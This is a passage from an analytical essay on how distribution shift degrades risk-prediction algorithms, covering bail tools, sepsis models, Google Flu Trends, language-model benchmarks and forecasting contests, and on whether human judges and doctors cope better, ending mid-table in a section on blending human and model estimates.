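$$4 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.444, \qquad \text{so the risk is} \quad \frac{0.444}{1 + 0.444} \approx 31\%$$

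The fall in the base rate multiplies every patient's odds by the same 0.444, with these results:

| Risk according to the model | True risk after the base rate halves |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 80% |

The order of the patients has not changed, so a researcher who checked only the AUC would find nothing wrong. But a hospital that treats everyone with a score above 40% would now be treating some patients whose true risk is about 23%.

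### Why learned patterns stop holding

A model may learn a correlation that holds only in its training data. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, recounts the case of a model for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers took images of infected patients from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The model did very well in testing, partly because it had learned to tell the two collections apart by details such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Those details don't help identify infected patients in a hospital that uses the same X-ray machine for everyone.

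Algorithms can also err when they extrapolate beyond their training data. A formula fitted to defendants aged 18 to 40 might show risk falling by a steady amount with each year of age. For a 75-year-old, it will extend that line another 35 years. A decision tree will instead treat this person like the oldest defendants in its training data. Either estimate could be right, but the training data contain no evidence about people that old, and the output looks like any other estimate.

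A model may assign a category to an input that fits none of them. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types on photographs of faces. It classified every face as a vascular lesion. More ordinary changes also reduced accuracy. The skin model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on a different set of skin images. The accuracy of a model for classifying breathing sounds fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from another collection, made with a particular electronic stethoscope. Guessing at random among its four categories would have been right about 25% of the time, so the new recordings must have caused systematic errors. These models date from 2021 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

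Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect without any change in the people. Suppose doctors order a lactate blood test only when they suspect sepsis. The mere existence of a result then predicts sepsis, and a model will learn this. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, the existence of a result no longer predicts sepsis. Similarly, if police start issuing warnings for offences that used to lead to arrest, defendants will have shorter records than equally active offenders had before.

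Decisions based on a model can alter the outcomes that developers later use to train or test it. Suppose a model flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, doctors give antibiotics early, and the patient never develops it. The record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. A new model trained on enough records like this will give such patients lower risk scores and may stop flagging them.

An alert can also look more accurate than it is because of how doctors respond to it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used a standard definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert that prompts doctors to do both can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not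 changed after the hospitals switched to the new model, which suggests that this effect was small in their study.

### Bail tools after a reform

Reformers who introduce a risk score often make other changes to bail at the same time, such as texting defendants reminders before their court dates. Koepke and Robinson argued in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that this makes the scores out of date from the start. The tools were trained on data about defendants under the old system, so their scores cannot reflect any reduction in risk that the reforms bring. Koepke and Robinson called the results "zombie predictions" and expected them to overestimate risk most in the places with the most extensive reforms.

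A hypothetical example shows how this could affect ranking as well as calibration. Suppose that of 100 defendants with the same score, 30 used to miss court, 20 because they forgot and ten because they fled. If text reminders stop all 20 from forgetting, only ten will miss court. Of another 100 defendants with a lower score, 20 used to miss court, nearly all because they fled. Reminders hardly change that group's rate, so the lower-scoring group is now the riskier one. The tool cannot correct the order unless it has data that distinguish defendants who forget from those who flee.

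This argument is about what should happen. Its practical importance depends on how well a given reform works, because the old predictions would stay roughly right if the reform changed little.

### Two generations in Chicago

The best measurements of how well crime predictions hold up over time come from *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023). The study followed 1,057 Chicago residents from childhood and matched them to arrest records up to 2020. The researchers trained models on an older group, born between 1979 and 1988, to predict whether each person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to a younger group born in the mid-1990s.

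One model used six well-known risk factors, including sex, self-control and family poverty. For the older group it was almost perfectly calibrated. For the younger group it overestimated the probability of arrest by about 89%, so people with a predicted risk of 40% had a true risk of about 21%. A model that used 35 facts about each person overestimated it by 56%. Changing the type of algorithm, such as from a simpler formula to a random forest, made little difference. The models overestimated risk for Black, Latino and white participants alike.

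The models' ranking of people by risk also worsened, but by less. The AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the six-factor model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the larger one. Montana and colleagues then trained models on the younger group and compared whom the old and new versions placed in the riskiest quarter. On average, the two versions agreed on only 53% of these people. With so few participants, some of the disagreement must be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the overlap was between 65% and 98% when the researchers ranked the older group using different algorithms and sets of facts.

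Was this simply a fall in the base rate? Arrests in Chicago had dropped steeply, with the major types falling by at least two-thirds. The six-factor model makes it possible to check, because it is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts to get the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log \frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, which is the same as adding a constant to the logarithm. It would change the intercept $\beta_0$ and leave every other weight alone. These are some of the weights from the two generations, where a positive weight raises the predicted risk:

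| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |

The intercept fell by enough to multiply everyone's odds by about 0.4. Being male and having low self-control predicted arrest about as well as before. But having a single caregiver became a much stronger sign of risk, and having an immigrant caregiver changed from a sign of low risk to a sign of high risk, which are both examples of concept shift. The changes in individual weights are somewhat uncertain, since different versions of the model gave different lists of which ones had changed.

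The people studied were ordinary residents, and most of the models used facts about childhood and family to predict seven years ahead. Bail tools predict over a shorter period and rely on criminal records. Montana and colleagues partly addressed these differences by adding recent arrests to the models, which reduced the overestimates to about 67% and 35%. A version that used arrests from ages 17 to 21 to predict arrest from ages 22 to 24 gave similar results. Nobody has yet shown errors of the same size among people facing charges.

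The old models overestimated risk because arrests were falling at the time. Many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, and a model trained in a quiet period will underestimate risk in a more violent one. Montana and colleagues compare the problem to Google Flu Trends, which badly overestimated flu after Google changed its search algorithm.

### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

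Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

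The best-known outside test appeared in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Later tests varied widely. The meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.65 across three studies with more than 900,000 cases, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

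Distribution shift was only part of the cause of this failure, although people often cite it as an example of shift. Wong and colleagues list several likely causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order can score well in a test that credits any prediction before the official onset of sepsis, yet do badly in a stricter test. Epic and its critics also used different definitions of sepsis. The gap between 0.76 and 0.63 therefore cannot be attributed solely to moving the model to a new hospital.

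Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The method is now common for data in rows and columns, the form most court and hospital records take. Hospitals can fit the model to data from their own past patients before using it.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it was better at every site. Local fitting may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic also changed the algorithm and other parts of the design. All four systems had fitted the model locally, so the study did not test how well it works without this step.

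Even after local fitting, the same score meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients at each site had sepsis, so most alerts were false.

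The differences in AUC show that more than the base rate varied between hospitals, since label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. The model did worst at the two academic centres that take the most complicated patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital, whose cases are harder to predict.

Accuracy held up better over time than across locations, at least over a short period. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The hospitals trained it on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. It then ran from March to August 2024 without showing doctors its scores, so it could not influence their decisions. Its AUC was 0.89 for the sepsis definition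 it was trained on, and the researchers found no decline from week to week. A locally trained model can evidently stay accurate through a year or more of ordinary change.

The same study found less reassuring differences within those hospitals. For predictions about the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions from before a doctor's first lactate order, the overall AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics caused no comparable drop. The lactate result suggests that the new model, like the old one, makes some of its most accurate predictions after doctors have started to worry. If a hospital changed when its doctors order lactate, the model's accuracy might change too.

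### Inconsistency in language models

Language models learn from far more varied material than a sepsis model does, so fewer cases are likely to be entirely new to them. They have a different weakness that is easy to confuse with distribution shift. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Each group of four questions had an original and three close variants that changed the names, order or layout. A model got full marks for a group only if it answered all four questions correctly four times each.

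The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they got full marks on only 86% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers right and full marks on 92.4% of the groups. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in only about 70% of the groups. It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single answers right and full marks on 63% of the groups. Across all the models, about half of the lost marks came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

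The exam by Kelly and colleagues doesn't compare familiar data with unfamiliar data, because both the original questions and the variants were newly written. It therefore can't show whether models do better on familiar questions than on altered ones, as they should if distribution shift caused their errors. The 12 best models did about equally well on the originals and the variants, with a gap of at most 4.5 percentage points. The exam measures how consistently models answer questions of the same kind, and the same question when it is repeated.

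Unlike a fixed formula, a language model that estimates a defendant's risk from a written description may give a different number if someone reorders the sentences. This inconsistency matters for risk assessment just as a judge's does. Averaging several answers would reduce the noise, but it would not help with questions that the model gets wrong every time.

One type of mistake in the exam does resemble a failure under distribution shift. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. A model making the same mistake in a risk estimate would give the usual answer for a type of case and ignore the fact that makes a particular case unusual. Misreading images was a much more common problem, accounting for almost three-quarters of wrong answers.

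On the exam, people and models also had trouble with different things. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. None of the questions asked for a probability, and the researchers had chosen questions that at least one model had failed, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

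Language models have one possible advantage when conditions change, because a user can tell them what changed. The PSA has no place to enter that a county now sends text reminders, but a user can include this in a prompt to a language model. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't address whether the model would then lower its estimates by the right amount.

### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration keeps the old model and adjusts its output. A common method takes the model's probability $p$ and calculates a new one, $p'$, from

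$$\log \frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit recent outcomes. For label shift, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. In the infection example, $a$ is $\log 0.444$, or about −0.81, which changes every 50% prediction to 31% and fully corrects the model. Because the developer has to estimate only two numbers, a few hundred recent cases may be enough.

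Under label shift, a hospital can estimate the new base rate before it knows who is infected. In the example, 20% of infected patients and 5% of the others got the 50% score. If the new base rate is $\pi$, the share of all patients with that score will be $0.20\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)$. The hospital observes the score in 65 of 1,000 patients, or 6.5%, and solving for $\pi$ gives 10%. This method works only if the shift is label shift. Under concept shift, the scores can stay the same while the outcomes change.

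Recalibration does not change how a model ranks people, as long as $b$ is positive. In Chicago, it could have lowered the average prediction for the younger group to the right level. But the model would still have treated having an immigrant caregiver as a sign of low risk, when for this generation it had become a sign of high risk. Its predictions would have been right on average, but too low for people with immigrant caregivers and too high for others.

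Retraining re-estimates all the weights from newer cases, so it can also correct how the model ranks cases by risk. Its main difficulty is that it needs outcomes. A hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but predictions of arrest between ages 17 and 24 take seven years to check. By the time researchers had full records for people born in 1995, those born in 2002 were already turning 17, and a model trained on the first group might be out of date for the second.

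Developers also face a trade-off in how much old data to keep. If they use only the latest cases, they have so few that the model's weights will fit chance patterns, but if they use every case, the weights will be stable and describe the past. Montana and colleagues suggest a compromise in which older cases count for less. If a case's influence halved every two years, a ten-year-old case would count for $1/32$ as much as a new one. They note that someone would still have to test which version works.

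Montana and colleagues report that risk tools commonly go ten years or more without an update. New York City's pretrial agency developed a tool in 2003 and used it unchanged until 2020. Part of the damage that changing data cause in criminal justice therefore comes from neglect, and more frequent updates could reduce it.

But some of it would remain, because retraining doesn't recover the outcomes of defendants whom judges jailed, and it can make the model worse if the model's own alerts have changed the records. It also can't use facts that nobody recorded. When Montana and colleagues added measures of neighbourhood poverty and housing at several ages, the models overestimated the younger group's risk as much as before. Robert Sampson, who worked on the study, writes in Vital City that updating alone cannot solve the problem, and that researchers need to study how the meaning of common risk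 factors changes between generations.

Both methods also require data from the new conditions, which take time to accumulate. On the day a new bail law takes effect, a court has no outcomes under that law with which to recalibrate or retrain its tool. Until those outcomes come in, the court can keep using the old scores, adjust them by guesswork, or rely more on its judges.

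## Whether people cope better with the same changes

A court that falls back on its judges after a new bail law is assuming that the judges' estimates will hold up better than the old risk scores (premise 3).

### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known case for trusting a person over a formula comes from Paul Meehl, whose 1954 tally showed professionals doing badly against formulas. Meehl imagined a formula that uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion score to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, and nobody sensible would still rely on the formula.

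The doctor does better here because the formula lacks a fact that the doctor has. The formula would also have predicted a night at home if its data had recorded broken legs and included enough professors with one. The case involves nothing new, since people with broken legs have always tended to stay in, and the doctor only has to apply that well-known pattern.

Distribution shift is harder for a judge to handle than a broken leg. If a defendant is in hospital on the day of the hearing, that fact is enough to predict that they will miss it. Suppose instead that a court starts holding its hearings by video. The judge knows about the change, which the PSA has no input for, and can infer that the old scores may be unreliable. But to correct them, the judge has to estimate how many defendants who would have missed a hearing in person will now attend, and whether those without a reliable phone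 will do worse than before, without ever having seen how video hearings affect attendance.

Broken-leg cases also occur in stable conditions, so they would support premise 3 only if a change made such decisive facts more common, or if people who learned of a change could adjust for it by about the right amount.

### Risk, uncertainty and the stable-world principle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a broader argument, based on an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty. "Risk" in this narrow sense means that all the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown and may change, and there may be outcomes that nobody has thought of. A bail court whose laws and population stay the same for years is fairly close to a situation of risk, but a reform moves it towards uncertainty.

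Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human psychology has evolved to deal with uncertainty. *Psychological AI* gives chess and Go as examples of stable problems. Under this principle, heuristics, which are simple rules of thumb that use very little information, are better suited to situations where the future can differ unpredictably from the past.

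Some arithmetic shows why using little information can help. Suppose a forecaster predicts next week's figure by averaging the last $n$ weeks. If the true level never changes, and each week's figure varies around it independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A long memory pays off here. Using one week gives an error of $2\sigma^2$, and using 52 weeks gives about $1.02\sigma^2$. Now suppose there is hardly any noise, but the level suddenly jumps by $J$ and stays there. The first forecast after the jump is wrong by $J$ whatever the value of $n$. The forecaster then has to wait for the old weeks to drop out of the average, and the errors along the way add up to

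$$J + J\,\frac{n-1}{n} + \dots + J\,\frac{1}{n} = \frac{J(n+1)}{2}$$

The total is $J$ with one week of memory and $26.5J$ with 52 weeks. The best memory length therefore depends on how often the level jumps and how noisy the figures are.

This supports using simple rules that ignore older data, rather than elaborate ones, when conditions are unstable. It isn't evidence that people cope better, since a computer can use one week of data as easily as 52.

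### Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

Gigerenzer and three colleagues tested the principle on Google Flu Trends, a well-known failure of big-data forecasting. Google's engineers had picked 45 search queries out of 50 million and combined them to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. Over the following year, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

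A correlation can be high even when the estimates are far off, because a constant gap between estimates and true values doesn't affect it. Estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. In 2009 the model missed the swine flu outbreak, which arrived in summer, when flu had been rare in its training data. Google expanded the model to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, at times by more than 50%. Google shut it down in 2015, after two more updates.

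*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the model with a "recency heuristic", which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the latest share the CDC has published. The comparison covered every week for which Google made an estimate, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. Google's estimates were off by 0.38 percentage points on average, and the heuristic's by 0.20. The heuristic was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US regions.

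The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly less accurate data to copy. With the first-release figures, where available, the average error was 0.42 points for Google's model and 0.27 for the heuristic. A two-parameter regression, which the researchers re-estimated each week from the same CDC reports, had an average error of 0.24. Google's model could work without waiting for an official count, an advantage these figures don't measure.

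The recency heuristic did well because its information was only a week old, not just because it was simple. An equally simple rule, which copied the figure from the same time in the previous year, missed the swine flu and had an average error of 0.73 points, almost twice Google's.

Both the heuristic and the regression in this test are algorithms, and no person made a forecast. The result therefore favours simple methods that adapt quickly, but it doesn't show how well an unaided doctor or official would have done. Katsikopoulos and colleagues took the heuristic from research on how people respond to rapid change, but people don't apply it so strictly. They also remember last winter's epidemic and read alarming news stories. Giving recent events so much weight means neglecting base rates, which is usually a mistake and helps only when the base rate is out of date.

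The heuristic also had very good data to copy, since each weekly figure summarises many doctor visits. A judge's latest observation, by contrast, is one defendant who did or didn't come back to court, so copying it would mean giving the next defendant a risk of either 0% or 100%.

People can supply a good rule even if they don't forecast individual cases well. Managers at an airline and a clothing company said they considered a customer lost after nine months without a purchase. When researchers applied that rule mechanically, it misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%.

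The same article mentions one comparison that did involve human experts, and it goes against premise 3. In a 1998 book, William Sherden concluded that economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for very stable quantities, such as government spending, and less accurate for volatile ones, such as interest rates. The two were about equally accurate for quantities in between, such as economic growth. Economists use models of their own, so these were not purely human judgements, but their advantage over simple rules disappeared in the conditions where people are supposed to be most useful.

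### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Experts often do better than economists predicting interest rates, and psychologists have a reasonably good account of when. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out to find where they disagreed. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose quick judgements were impressively good. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition:

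1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who moved to the unit from an adult ward would therefore have had some intuitions that were exactly wrong, much as the Chicago models had the wrong sign for immigrant caregivers in the younger generation.

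This is a problem for premise 3, because a change in conditions can leave both requirements unmet. Old cues may stop being valid, and even if the new situation is just as regular, nobody has practised in it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire crew in a skyscraper where unexpected damage has stripped the heat shielding from the supports. Years of ordinary fires would not have taught the crew how soon such a building might fall.

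People can relearn, but they need data to do it, just as a model does. Suppose the rate of missed court dates falls from 20% to 10% after a reform, and a judge keeps a perfect tally of the next 50 defendants released. The judge should see about five missed dates instead of ten. But even if the rate were still 20%, about one judge in 20 would see five or fewer by chance, so the judge couldn't be confident that the rate had fallen. A court that pooled the records of ten such judges would have 500 cases by then, enough to recalibrate its tool. In an emergency department, where some outcomes are clear within days, doctors would relearn faster.

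Judges' performance is not strong to begin with either. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that sorted occupations by whether experience made people good at them. Court judges were among the poor performers, along with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Doctors and nurses appeared in both groups because they were expert at only some parts of their work. Shanteau also found that experts did better when the things they judged stayed the same.

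The ability to notice that a situation is abnormal might survive a change better than other human abilities. Kahneman and Klein regard it as a mark of true expertise, and some doctors are good at sensing that a patient fits no familiar category and needs a more careful search for the diagnosis. The skin model that classified photographs of faces as vascular lesions had no such safeguard, and no dermatologist would have made that mistake. But someone who recognises a strange case may still have no idea what the risk is. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people are much worse at noticing when their own intuition is faulty. People's confidence depends largely on whether the evidence seems consistent, and weak evidence can seem very consistent.

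### Recognising objects in altered pictures

A direct test of premise 3 must measure the accuracy of both people and an algorithm before and after the same change. Few studies of courts or hospitals provide all four measurements. Studies of image recognition do, because researchers can alter a set of pictures and give the same ones to people and models.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection. The photographs came from ImageNet and from ImageNetV2, a newer set closely matched to it. The people were equally accurate on both sets, but every model was less accurate on the new one. On the 590 object categories, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the old photographs and 10% higher on the new ones. This matches what premise 3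 predicts, but the study covers only naming objects and the models of 2020.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Some sets contained sketches or silhouettes, and others added increasing amounts of noise, blur or similar damage. Earlier models had done far worse than people on images like these, but the best of the new ones matched or beat people on most of the sets.

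People saw each image for a fifth of a second before a meaningless pattern replaced it. The researchers chose this limit because most of the models process an image in a single pass, and a longer look would have let people reconsider. This makes the comparison fair for first glances, but a radiologist can study an X-ray for several minutes.

More training data helped the models most. A standard model was trained on about a million images, and some of the best were trained on between 14 million and 940 million. People's earlier lead may have come partly from wider experience. Anyone who has driven in fog or read a comic has seen blurred shapes or line drawings, but a training set of a million clear photographs contains few of either. If so, people may lose their advantage when a change is unfamiliar to both them and the models.

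Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. Nobody can list a person's "training data", so it is unclear which images count as out-of-distribution for people. They therefore reanalysed the human results from 2021 and ranked each alteration by how much it reduced people's accuracy. People did measurably worse under 58 of the 65 alterations than on clear images. Under the 11 most extreme, they did no better than guessing among the 16 possible answers.

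People's accuracy also falls, sometimes completely. Xu and colleagues found that models were usually more accurate than people on clear images, while people often did better under heavy blur. A joint decision could exploit this switch. However, the switch does not happen with every kind of image damage, so a hospital would need to check the particular fault before assuming that its doctors would read poor images better than its model.

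Current systems have also improved on problems meant to be new to them. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in this year's contest solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. The entrants knew the puzzle format and had time to design systems for it, whereas changes in a court or hospital have no set format to prepare for. Still, we can no longer safely assume that machines fail whenever a problem is new.

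### Skin disease on darker skin

In dermatology, doctors and models can both lack experience with the same kinds of patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, who could each suggest up to four diagnoses per image. The dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

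People and models can have the same weakness. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three skin-diagnosis models on photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. All three models and the dermatologists who judged the images did worse on dark skin than on light skin. A likely reason is that textbooks and training datasets mostly show light skin.

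A clinic that adopted a model trained mostly on light skin might send patients with dark skin to a doctor instead. That would be sensible only if the clinic's doctors had seen more such patients than were in the model's data. The data included few of them because few were in the medical system that produced it, and the doctors trained in that same system, so they may also have seen few.

### Forecasting Covid-19

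The Covid-19 pandemic changed conditions for forecasters and models at the same time. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. They asked each person to predict four figures about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year, and to give a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. If people were well calibrated, their ranges would contain three of the four true figures on average. The experts did better than the public, but their ranges contained an average of 1.8, and they substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be.

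This shows that experts can be badly calibrated in new conditions, but it doesn't compare them with models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. They combined forecasts from researchers and volunteers into a crowd forecast and compared it with the combined forecast of models that other teams had submitted to a shared project. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths.

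The difference between cases and deaths makes sense because deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can work forward from infections that have already happened. Future cases depend more on things like a coming lockdown or a holiday, which a person can read about before they affect the data. This is some of the better evidence for premise 3, because people seem to have done best where they could learn of a change before it showed in the data. But Bosse and colleagues could not compare the same people and models before the pandemic, the crowd was overconfident, and a crowd's combined forecast is steadier than one official's.

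### Professional forecasters and bots

Forecasting contests offer a more recent test, with language models instead of epidemic models. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest with questions about future events, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Outside developers enter bots, which typically search for news, get a probability from one or more language models, and submit an answer. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus then combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots, which it selects using other questions.

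The comparison uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave probability $p_{\text{bots}}$ to what eventually happened and the professionals gave it $p_{\text{pros}}$, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

If the bots gave the true outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score about −22. Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons:

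| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025 the professionals had a large, statistically significant lead. By summer 2026 the lead was so small that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that wide by chance about 94% of the time. That does not prove the teams are equal. In spring, when the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, Metaculus warned against calling the result a tie, but that interval is narrow enough to rule out a lead close to the previous year's.

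The best people still did better individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in spring. The bots' performance also depended on who built them. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten, and in spring none of the basic bots that Metaculus runs made the top ten.

These results weaken the idea that people have a general advantage with events that are not in any training data. They test less directly what happens when conditions change, because most future events continue what is already happening. Metaculus even prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A forecaster who always bet on continuity could do well in a quiet season and badly in a turbulent one. Testing premise 3 would require separating the questions on which an established pattern broke from those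 on which it held, and comparing how much less accurate each team was when the pattern broke.

A second contest supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the two groups did not forecast the same events under the same conditions.

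Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which its forecasters barely changed their predictions after a prominent piece of news, because the Fed itself had given no signal. They turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that follows market prices would have moved with the market. If that is right, the skill lay in ignoring the latest information, the opposite of what beat Google Flu Trends. A forecaster would then have to know which kind of change was under way before deciding whether to act on the latest news.

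## When different errors make a joint decision better

Premise 4 is that people's errors differ enough from an algorithm's, and recognisably enough, for some joint rule to do better than either alone. A joint rule can blend the two estimates on every case, or it can give each case to whichever is likely to be more accurate on it. Simple arithmetic shows what a court or hospital would need to know to make either approach work.

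### Blending two estimates

Suppose a model and a doctor each estimate a patient's risk, and neither is too high or too low on average. The standard deviation of the model's errors, which measures how widely they spread, is $\sigma_1$. The doctor's is $\sigma_2$, which is larger. The error correlation is $\rho$. If a blend gives the doctor's estimate a weight of $w$ and the model's a weight of $1-w$, its average squared error is

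$$(1-w)^2\sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight for the doctor:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The bottom of this fraction is the average squared difference between the two estimates, so it is always positive if they ever disagree. The weight is therefore positive only when the top is, which means

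$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

Combining the worse estimate with the better one helps only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the better estimate's error spread divided by the worse one's. If the doctor and the model are equally accurate, any correlation below 1 is low enough. If the doctor's errors spread twice as widely as the model's, the correlation has to be below 0.5.

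For example, let the model's errors have a spread of 10 percentage points and the doctor's 15, so that the limit is 0.67:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the doctor | Spread with the best weight | Spread with equal weights |
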